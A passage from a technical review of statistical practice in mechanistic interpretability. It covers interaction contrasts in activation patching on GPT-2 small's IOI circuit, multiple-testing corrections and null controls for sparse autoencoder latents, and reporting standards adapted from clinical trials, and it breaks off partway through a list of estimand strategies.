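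### The four-point contrast on one IOI connection

A direct test of whether B's effect carries over needs two runs that single patching leaves out. Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to u and B's to v, with 0 standing for the clean output. The four-point contrast is B's effect when A has its new output, Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0), minus B's effect when A has its clean output, Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0).

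The interaction between A and B is zero if B has the same effect after the change to A as before. Patching B alone gives Y(0, v), but patching A alone does not give Y(u, 0), because B recomputes its output from the patched A. To get Y(u, 0), the researcher has to patch A while holding B at its clean output. Y(u, v) requires patching both.

Kadu and colleagues tested connections from four S-Inhibition heads, which steer copying away from the repeated name, to the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Across three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations of head pair and prompt ran without errors and had enough variation in the output to analyse. Each had 256 joint patches. The root-mean-square contrast over these patches had a median of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest single contrast in each combination had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect, and none exceeded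 about 0.30 logits.

A statistical model could not replace the two extra runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the single patches and used it to predict the contrasts. Its median error was 7.45 logits, while predicting zero every time gave an error of 0.010.

For the preregistered replication, they fixed the criteria and analysis code before running 24 new prompts from eight templates. The typical contrast had to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, in at least seven templates. All eight passed both tests, with values of 0.007 to 0.018 logits and 0.52% to 0.88% of the range. The first criterion was easy to meet, since 0.10 logits is 14 times the median from the original prompts. The second is more demanding, but 1% of the full range is still roughly 6.5% of the typical effect in the original data. The median template value was 0.013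 logits, nearly twice the original median. The contrast is still small, but the 2.62% figure is probably slightly optimistic for new prompts.

The replication also compared these heads with four control heads from early layers that have no known role in IOI. Such small contrasts could be rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues measured the numerical noise floor by repeating every patched run in reverse order with a batch size of 7 instead of 16. The contrast typically changed by about 0.00003 logits. They had decided in advance to count a comparison only if at least 90% of the captures in each group had a contrast more than ten times their own noise floor. All 281 circuit-head captures did, but only 111 of the 268 control captures did, so the comparison did not count.

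The comparison with the controls is therefore unresolved. The median contrast was about 50 times larger for the circuit heads than for the controls, but Kadu and colleagues base no claim on this. They treat the whole result as exploratory because their rule required every criterion to pass. Higher numerical precision would probably lower the floor, but any difference could still come from depth, because the controls are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

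### Large interactions in one study, small in the other

Both studies used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but interactions were large enough to change the ranking of the heads in one and almost negligible in the other. The results differ mainly because the S-Inhibition heads work mostly by changing what the Name Movers attend to, and the four-point contrast excludes this route by fixing the Name Mover's output, as Kadu and colleagues acknowledge. An invented example with five runs shows how much fixing that output changes the result.

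| S-Inhibition head | Name Mover | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| Clean | Patched | 1.5 |
| Patched | Recomputes | 1.0 |
| Patched | Held at clean output | 2.8 |
| Patched | Patched | 1.3 |

The four-point contrast uses the run in which the Name Mover is held at its clean output, and gives 1.3 − 2.8 − 1.5 + 3.0 = 0. An ordinary factorial experiment uses the run in which the Name Mover recomputes its output, and gives 1.3 − 1.0 − 1.5 + 3.0 = 1.8. The difference of 1.8 logits is the part of the S-Inhibition head's effect that passes through the Name Mover. Two heads in a chain will therefore usually interact in an ordinary factorial experiment, even if the final layers only add their outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that supplies it with information about the repeated name. Ablating both heads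 did up to 0.50 logits less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

The second factor also differs in size. Kadu and colleagues changed one other head, while the comparison of noising and denoising changes everything that bypasses the component. By the curvature formula, a smaller change in the second factor should give a smaller interaction. Experiments that change two components and let later layers recompute can give interactions of intermediate size. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) ablated one head and one MLP in three cases. In two of them, both with IOI-style prompts, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 12% and 33% of the two effects' combined size.

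The results are compatible, but they support different uses of a patching effect. If a researcher knows the outputs of an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover, adding their separate effects on the logit difference gives a good approximation of their combined effect for the states tested. Adding the effects of two ordinary patches does not, because the first patch changes the output that the second one replaces.

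### Too many combinations

With k components, a full factorial design needs 2ᵏ runs per prompt. That is 16 runs for four heads and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Testing only pairs takes fewer runs, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small still form 10,296 pairs, and pairwise tests can miss an effect that appears only when three heads are patched together.

Patching groups of components reduces the number of runs. The IOI circuit has seven groups of heads with similar roles, so 128 runs per prompt cover every combination of groups. This requires knowing the groups beforehand. Another way is to measure only how each head interacts with one chosen group. Gong and colleagues measured every other head's effect twice, once with the three main Name Movers intact and once with them ablated, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This takes about 284 runs per prompt,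 and the growth includes interactions of every order between the head and the ablated group. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the result depended on which heads were ablated.

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four parts of a coding agent with eight of the 16 combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to language model training with 16 of the 32. In both experiments, each run takes far more computation than a patched forward pass.

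Running only some of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The usual half-design for four heads includes all eight combinations of A, B and C, with D patched whenever an odd number of the other three are patched. Suppose D does nothing, and A, B and C are interchangeable, so that the logit difference stays at 3 unless all three are patched.

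| A | B | C | D | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | – | 3 |
| patched | – | – | patched | 3 |
| – | patched | – | patched | 3 |
| – | – | patched | patched | 3 |
| patched | patched | – | – | 3 |
| patched | – | patched | – | 3 |
| – | patched | patched | – | 3 |
| patched | patched | patched | patched | 0 |

The average logit difference is 2.25 with D patched and 3 with D intact, so D appears to have a main effect of −0.75. The estimates for A, B and C are also −0.75. In these eight runs, the main effect of D is aliased with the three-way interaction of the other heads, and more prompts would not separate the two effects. A ninth run that patches A, B and C but not D would separate them. It gives 0, the same as patching all four heads, so D made no difference.

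Engineers often accept this risk because three-way interactions tend to be small in their experiments. Backup heads make that assumption doubtful for language models. For four heads in a small model, the full 16 runs are a better choice. A fraction makes more sense for screening ten or more groups, if the researcher then uses new prompts to test every combination of the few that stand out.

When there are too many components for a systematic design, researchers can patch random subsets instead. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, zeroed random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fitted a model that included interactions between heads to predict its accuracy on history questions. They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. In early, middle and late layers, these heads preserved more accuracy than those chosen using a model without interactions.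 Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones.

This method gives every subset of heads the same probability, so a typical run patches out about half of them. A head's main effect then describes its role in a badly damaged network, which may be very different from its role in the intact one. Patching each head independently with a probability of 10% would keep the runs closer to the intact model. However, any given pair would be patched together in only 1% of runs instead of 25%, so estimating its interaction would take many more runs.

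## Null models and multiple comparisons across thousands of features

Some searches for the parts of a model behind a behaviour cover tens of thousands of candidates, whereas GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads. The candidates usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of candidate features. Each unit, or latent, adds a fixed direction to the activation when it is active, and often only a few dozen latents are active on a given token. To ablate a latent, the researcher subtracts its contribution and lets the later layers recompute. With so many latents to test, some will appear to matter by chance.

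A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, here that the latent has no effect, is true. Suppose an autoencoder has 32,768 latents and none affects the output. Testing each one at the 5% level will still produce about 1638 significant results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0000015. The estimated effect then has to be 4.81 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With a standard deviation of 0.70 logits, detecting a mean effect of 0.1 logits with 80% probability takes about 385 prompts for a single test and about 1560 with the correction.

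### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. When a researcher is looking for latents to study further, a few false positives do little harm, so they may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with the threshold q × i/m, where q is the target false discovery rate. The researcher then finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and reports the results at ranks 1 through i. The following example uses ten invented p-values and a target of 5%.

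| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.039 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | no | no |

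The procedure reports five latents, compared with six without correction and two with Bonferroni. The third latent misses its own threshold but still counts because the fifth meets its threshold of 0.025. At that cutoff, ten latents with no effect would produce 0.25 false findings on average. Five latents meet the cutoff, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.25/5, or 5%. The procedure limits the average share over many studies, so the share in any one study can be higher.

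The result for one latent depends on which others are in the family of tests. Adding ten latents with obvious effects to the table would move the p-value of 0.039 to rank 16 of 20, where it would pass because the threshold is 0.040. Researchers should therefore define the family before they see the results.

A correction also covers only the tests in its family. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated latents that respond to a single word and tested in each layer whether this lowered the word's logit. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the effect was significant in 178 of 208 layers. This supports a claim about the average effect of such latents in those layers, but not about any particular latent. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied the same correction to 18 combinations of model and intervention,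 and 14 remained significant. These tests did not concern individual components either.

### 146 significant latents and one word

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared the activity of 24,576 latents on 61 IOI prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong with their activity on 239 that it got right. They used Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, because they planned to interpret each significant latent by hand and wanted few false positives. After this correction, 146 latents were still significant.

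The latent with the largest difference has a description about cryptographic keys, and was on average 56 times as active on the failed prompts. It fired almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 19 of the other 255. Ablating the latent reduced the number of right answers on the 45 prompts from three to two. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the model always failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts, but this latent had the largest difference only once.

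The other latents in the top ten probably also respond to the word "keys". A latent that was equally active on all 45 "keys" prompts and inactive on all others would have an average activity 55 times as high on the failed prompts. For the ten latents, this ratio ranges from about 44 to 77. Their differences are real, so no correction for multiple comparisons would remove them, but they amount to a single finding.

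Bonferroni and Holm remain valid however strongly the latents are correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, the researcher has to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 tests. Correlation also makes false findings cluster. If 500 latents with no effect always fire together, most studies will report none of them, but an occasional study may report all 500.

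### Flipping signs

The usual p-value assumes that the mean effect roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful for a latent that fires on only a few prompts, especially at a threshold of 0.0000015. A sign-flip test avoids this assumption. If a patch has no systematic effect, and an effect of +x on a prompt is as likely as −x, then randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects should give similar averages. In the five-prompt example from the first section, all the effects are negative. Only two of the 32 possible sign patterns, all negative and all positive, give an average as far from zero, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, compared with 0.034 from the usual test.

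Rare latents are hard to confirm with a sign-flip test, because an inactive latent has an effect of exactly zero, and flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents, a latent has to be active on at least 21 prompts, even if every effect has the same sign. For a claim about new templates, the researcher has to flip the signs of all effects from the same template together. With the 15 IOI templates, the smallest possible p-value is then 0.00006, 40 times the Bonferroni threshold.

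A researcher can also use sign flips to correct for multiple tests while accounting for correlations between latents. In each round, the researcher flips the signs of the effects on the same prompts for every latent and records the largest test statistic across latents. After 1000 rounds, a latent is significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima, which limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Correlated latents still have correlated statistics after the flips, so testing a thousand copies of one latent requires the same threshold as testing it once.

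When the two conditions use different prompts, the researcher shuffles the condition labels instead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used these shuffles to build a distribution of maxima, then compared it with the largest observed difference in activity between two groups of prompts. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two groups of 13 values by pooling all 26 and repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups. Shuffling the patched and unpatched scores within each prompt is equivalent to randomly flipping the sign of that prompt's effect.

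### E-values for results that arrive one by one

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it stays valid however often the researcher checks it. The imaginary capital in the betting method for confidence sequences is an e-value, and a single test at the 5% level rejects the null when that capital reaches 20.

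For m tests and a target false discovery rate q, the e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last rank k at which the e-value is at least m/(kq), and reports the top k latents. It controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between latents. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khera, is a rare case of applying it directly to ablation effects. Among 89 candidate latents for IOI in GPT-2 small, the procedure found six at a 5% target, which required each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs.

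The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of tests. In the earlier betting example, where each prompt multiplied the capital by 1.05, a single test took 62 prompts. Reaching an e-value of 297 would take 117 prompts. A lone discovery among 32,768 latents needs an e-value of 655,360, which would take 275 prompts, about 4.4 times as many as a single test.

### Effects that are real but trivial

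None of these corrections removes effects that are real but too small to matter. The usual null hypothesis is that a latent's mean effect is exactly zero. Researchers can exclude latents that never fire on the prompts without a test, because their effect is zero by definition. The null is almost never true for an active latent, because removing its contribution nearly always changes the later computation a little, and these changes are unlikely to cancel exactly across prompts. For example, a latent with a mean effect of 0.005 logits and a standard deviation of 0.05 changes the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by half a percent. With 3200 prompts, it still has an 80% chance of passing a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 tests.

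One solution is to set a minimum effect size, such as 0.1 logits, and count a latent only if its whole confidence interval lies beyond that value. Adding prompts then helps exclude trivial effects instead of making them significant. The threshold can noticeably change the result. Cho and colleagues found that, in one family of autoencoders, ablating a single-word latent lowered the word's logit in 88.3% of cases but changed it by more than 0.1 in only 69.7%.

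*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whole circuits against the null hypothesis that the circuit and the full model are equally likely, within a tolerance, to do better on a random prompt. All four circuits from trained transformers failed, while two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed. But a circuit passes whenever the data do not reject the null, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Showing that a circuit is equivalent to the model would require a confidence interval that lies entirely within the tolerance.

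### Matched random components

A minimum effect size is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can also compare a component with random ones of the same kind, which tests whether it matters more than they do. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), language models changed their answers because the prompt suggested a different one. Patching three attention heads reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10. The result looks like strong evidence for those heads when 17 is compared with zero, but much weaker evidence when it is compared with 10. The p-value for the latter comparison is between about 0.02 and 0.25, depending on how many reversals the two sets had in common.

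One random set doesn't show how much random sets vary. If B is the number of random sets and b is the number that do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The researcher therefore needs at least 19 random sets to get a p-value as low as 0.05.

Controls should resemble the tested component in every respect except the one in question. For heads, this includes depth, which the IOI replication did not match. For latents, it includes how often and how strongly they fire. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave each latent three controls with similar average activation. The paper also describes artificial controls that were too easy to beat. The tested latents made their associated token 137 to 187 times as likely as usual, while these controls made it only 1.0 to 1.2 times as likely.

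The outcome measure can also bias the comparison toward the tested latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), ablating a latent changed the logit of the token it promotes most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for a control of similar size. The control's effect was measured on the same token, so it was unlikely to be large.

Different controls rule out different explanations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compared its patches with patches of random heads, and with patches of the same heads using donors that followed the same rule but contained other words. The first comparison tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen heads, and the second tests whether it depends on the particular words.

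Shi and colleagues used random paths to test whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new edges, and measured how much the score changed. Repeating this gave a distribution of changes for edges that presumably do nothing. They then compared the change from removing each of the circuit's original edges with this distribution, using a Bonferroni correction. In two circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the model.

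### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar but harder problem. A correction would have removed the salmon's results, but some interpretability methods find large, statistically solid effects even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on many randomised versions of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a stronger result.

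The paper tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were significantly better. This is probably because random layers still pass on information about which words are in the text, and the words alone reveal a lot about both sentiment and parts of speech. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and the test may have lacked power.

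In Pythia-160M, a probe on the raw word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Passing the vectors through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's last layers than on random ones, so some of its accuracy there came from training.

All three experiments use probes, and random networks are probably a weaker control for patching than for probes. A random network cannot do the IOI task, so a patch has no behaviour to restore or destroy, and almost any head in a trained network will look important by comparison. Random networks are a more useful control for circuit searches, because a flexible search can find a circuit that fits even a random network. For patching single components, matched components in the trained network are a stricter control.

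No choice of null model solves the problem of redundancy, which the paper describes as more fundamental. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful, and testing more prompts cannot show which one to choose.

### Knockoffs and 129 sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called Model-X knockoffs to look for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. The data were 4096 sentences from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label. The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each latent's activations. The copies have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from all the originals and copies together, and each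 latent gets the score

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.

For a latent that adds no information about the labels, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be −0.3 as +0.3. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many uninformative latents have W above t. The procedure chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

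Enkhbayar set a target of 10% and selected 129 of 512 latents at t = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee requires copies drawn from the correct joint distribution of activations, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian. Latents are zero on many inputs and positive on the rest, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. One of the top ten latents was active on only 5% of inputs. This mismatch makes an original easy to tell from its copy even if the latent is uninformative, so the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. The paper's claim that the method does not assume normality does not hold for these copies.

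The 512 latents were those most active on average out of 32,768. This selection did not use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it leaves out 98% of the latents, including most that fire rarely. A latent can be informative but too weak to pass the test, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 carry no relevant signal does not follow.

The knockoff threshold cannot return only a few discoveries. Even if no latent has a large negative W, the numerator is still 1, so the procedure must select at least 10 latents at a 10% target, and at least 20 at 5%, or select none. Khera reports that Gaussian knockoffs selected none of the 89 IOI latents. If that comparison used this threshold at 5%, knockoffs could not have selected only the six latents found with e-values, however strong the evidence.

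The experiment also tested only whether latents are associated with human labels, without using the model's output. A latent can track sentiment perfectly without influencing any prediction.

### Associations and ablation effects

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how far associations differ from the effects of interventions across four models and eleven tasks. They used 7063 prompts to select latents and 1755 others to evaluate them. In one selection method, they scored each latent by its association with the log-probability of the right answer and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. Of the 756 combinations of latent and task that they could evaluate, 208 (28%) had a practically negligible ablation effect (at most 0.001 standard deviations of the log-probability), as estimated from the gradient. Controlling the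 false discovery rate for associations therefore does not control it for ablation effects.

For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the strongest association raised this to 0.353, and ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

They then compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a single latent: the gradient approximation used in attribution patching, and a probe that predicts the output from the activation at the last token. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and the probe 17% to 35%.

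The probe did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because it predicts no change for a latent that is inactive at the last token, which Guo and colleagues counted as a miss. In three of the four models, about 30% to 40% of the selected latents had a real gradient effect but a probe prediction of practically zero, almost always for this reason. Much of the gap therefore comes from using only the last token, and a probe that averages over positions would miss fewer effects. But the averaged versions they tried still exaggerated the effects considerably. The gradient's average error was also smaller than the probe's in every model, for example 0.026 compared with 0.329 standard deviations in GPT-2.

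Selecting latents by gradient also worked better on new prompts. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents using four fifths of the prompts, then ablated them on the rest. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Their advantage over the original association-based selection was not statistically clear. Guo and colleagues specified this comparison after seeing the main results but before running it.

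### Why the largest effect shrinks on new prompts

The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, because a latent ranks first partly through luck. Suppose none of 32,768 latents has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 logits, as with 196 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.70 across prompts. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.2 logits. If the true effects instead vary between latents with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest estimate will be about 0.29, but that latent's true effect will be only about half as large. A multiple-testing correction reduces the chance of reporting a latent with no effect, but it doesn't shrink the exaggerated estimates of the latents that pass.

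Remeasuring the chosen latents on new prompts removes the bias, because luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to an independent one. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) selected 71 latents on 18 contexts and ablated them on 18 others, where 14 of the latents never fired. Researchers who train their own autoencoder need a third dataset for training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its 1200 sequences for training, 20% for scoring latents and 20% for the final test.

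### Screening with gradients and confirming with ablation

A two-stage design combines attribution patching with fresh prompts. The researcher first computes attribution scores for every latent on one set of prompts and keeps, say, the top 200. They then ablate those 200 on new prompts, correct for 200 tests instead of 32,768, and report all the results, including the failures. The estimates come only from the second stage.

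The smaller family lowers the Bonferroni requirement from 4.81 to 3.66 standard errors. In the example with a true effect of 0.1 logits, the number of prompts falls from about 1560 to about 1000. Most of the reduction in compute comes from ablating fewer latents. Exact ablation of all 32,768 latents on 1560 prompts would take about 51 million forward passes. The second stage takes about 200,000, and screening on 1000 prompts adds about 3000, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. The actual reduction is smaller because inactive latents need no ablation run.

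The design depends on how well attribution ranks the latents. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, the size of the attribution score had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the actual effect over 303 ablations. Attention heads can be harder to rank. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that ranked 7th by exact patching on IOI but 27th by attribution, so a screen that kept the top 20 heads by attribution would have missed it.

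Testing the chosen latents on fresh prompts reveals false positives, but not the latents that the screen missed. To estimate how many it missed, the researcher can also ablate a random sample of the rejected latents. If none of 100 sampled latents has an effect above the declared minimum, the 95% upper bound on the share of rejected latents with such an effect is about 3%. Among more than 32,000 rejected latents, almost 1000 could still have effects above the minimum.

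## Audits of published studies and reporting rules from clinical trials

Readers can't correct for multiple tests without knowing how many components the researchers tried, or judge a standard error without knowing how many templates they used. A paper that gives only a mean effect leaves out both numbers. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials and have had reporting rules since 1996. In 2026 several groups proposed rules for interpretability, one of them after auditing published papers.

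### Ten papers, then thirty abstracts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. For activation patching, one such condition is that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway. They chose ten papers, including the original IOI study, to cover several methods, among them patching, sparse autoencoders and probes. One person coded every paper on four questions. Because the papers were not chosen at random, the counts are weak evidence of how common each practice is in the field.

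| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | Explicit with a stated basis: 0. Explicit without one: 2. Implicit: 8 |
| Assumptions in the main text | Separate section: 0. Partial discussion: 6. None: 4 |
| Test of an assumption | Full test: 0. Partial sensitivity analysis: 3. None: 7 |
| Validation score used as support for the causal claim | Yes: 5. Partly: 3. No: 2 |

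The last question is about scores such as faithfulness, which can be high even when a circuit omits a second route to the answer. Only two papers distinguished such scores from their assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

Two other people then independently coded 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 on the type of causal claim, 0.43 on the use of validation scores and 0.26 on whether the authors disclosed assumptions. The number of papers coded as substituting a validation score for stated assumptions was 19 if disagreements were resolved in the papers' favour and 26 if they were resolved the other way. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

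Lin and Liu consider it a robust result that none of the 30 papers had a separate section on identification assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts, which can't show whether the main text has such a section, so a count of zero was almost certain. The evidence on this point comes from the first ten papers, which one person coded. Lin and Liu also take the low agreement on assumptions as a sign that papers state them unclearly, but a vague coding rule would produce low agreement too. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the settled codes on this question was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08).

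Papers on activation patching did better than those on most other methods. Under the more lenient resolution, two of seven patching papers substituted a validation score for assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu attribute the better result to earlier work on misleading patching results. Their explanation is plausible, but seven papers are too few to establish a difference.

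None of the four questions covers sample sizes, confidence intervals, templates or discarded prompts, so the audit does not estimate how often patching papers fail to report them. Conference checklists do not supply this information either. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors whether their error bars are suitable and correctly defined. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers yes and mentions standard errors and confidence intervals. The question does not mention clustering, so other authors could also answer yes in good faith with a standard error that treats a thousand prompts from one template as independent.

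### What trials report, and when

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the main reporting standard for randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* presents the current version, a checklist of 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 317 people, mostly methodologists, and then settled the items with a panel of 30 experts. The principle is that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done", a phrase they quote from the statistician Douglas Altman.

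For each group, the diagram shows how many people the researchers assigned to a treatment, how many received it and how many they analysed, with reasons for every loss. If 200 patients start a drug and 60 drop out because it makes them feel worse, the average among the other 140 will make the drug look better than it is, and a reader who sees only that average cannot detect the bias.

Several other CONSORT items apply to patching with little change. Authors explain how they chose the sample size and whether they looked at the results before the trial ended. They define each outcome, including how they aggregate it, such as by mean or median. They report every effect with a measure of its precision, describe changes made after the trial began, and label each additional analysis as prespecified or post hoc. The items on random allocation matter less, because a patching study can run every prompt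 under both conditions. CONSORT's extension for trials in which each person receives both treatments is a closer model for paired prompts, and its extension for trials that randomise whole clusters, such as hospitals, is a closer model for shared templates.

Comparing a trial's final report with its protocol, the plan written before the trial, reveals whether the main outcome changed. The report alone cannot show which outcome the researchers originally planned to emphasise. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated the 2013 guideline for protocols. Its companion document, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, notes that protocols vary in completeness and often neglect key elements, although funders, ethics committees, regulators and journals rely on them.

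### The five parts of an estimand

A study can list all its methods and still leave unclear what it is trying to estimate. ICH, which issued the official definition of an estimand, finalised its E9(R1) guideline in November 2019, which divides an estimand into five attributes. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* explains that when a study states these attributes, readers don't have to infer the treatment effect from the methods and possibly get it wrong. Each attribute has a counterpart in patching.

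| Attribute | Drug trial | Patching study |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug and its alternative | The component, direction and baseline distribution, compared with the unpatched run |
| Population | Adults over 60 with high blood pressure | IOI prompts from a stated set of templates and names, with any exclusion rules |
| Variable | Blood pressure after 12 weeks | Logit difference at the last token |
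| Intercurrent events | A patient stops taking the drug | The patched model produces text that the scoring rule can't handle |
| Summary | Difference in means | Mean paired difference, with equal weight for each template |

Researchers sometimes discard prompts that the unpatched model answers wrongly, because there is no correct behaviour to explain. The result then applies only to prompts the model answers correctly. Suppose a patch has a mean effect of −1.2 logits on 300 prompts that the model gets right and −0.4 on 100 that it gets wrong. The mean for all 400 prompts is −1.0. Either −1.2 or −1.0 can be the right number to report, but a paper that reports −1.2 for "IOI prompts" overstates the effect by 20%.

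Filtering can also remove nearly all prompts of one type. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's IOI data, so dropping every prompt it got wrong would have cut the share of such prompts from 15% to about 1%. Filtering also complicates comparisons between models, since each model would be tested on a different set of prompts. Using only the prompts that both models answer correctly solves this, but the results then cover a narrower population of prompts.

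A wrong answer in the unpatched run is not an intercurrent event, because it doesn't depend on the patch. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect the measurements or their meaning. Suppose a study scores generated answers on 100 prompts. The unpatched model gets 90 right. The patched model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and on the other 20 it produces text that contains neither name. *From Concept to Claim* lists the five strategies in E9(R1) for such cases, and they lead to different results here:

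- A composite strategy counts unusable text as a wrong answer. Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%.
- A principal stratum strategy keeps only prompts that would give a usable answer under either condition. If the unpatched model got 74 of those 80 right, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 75%.
- A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, for instance by comparing only the logits of the two names.
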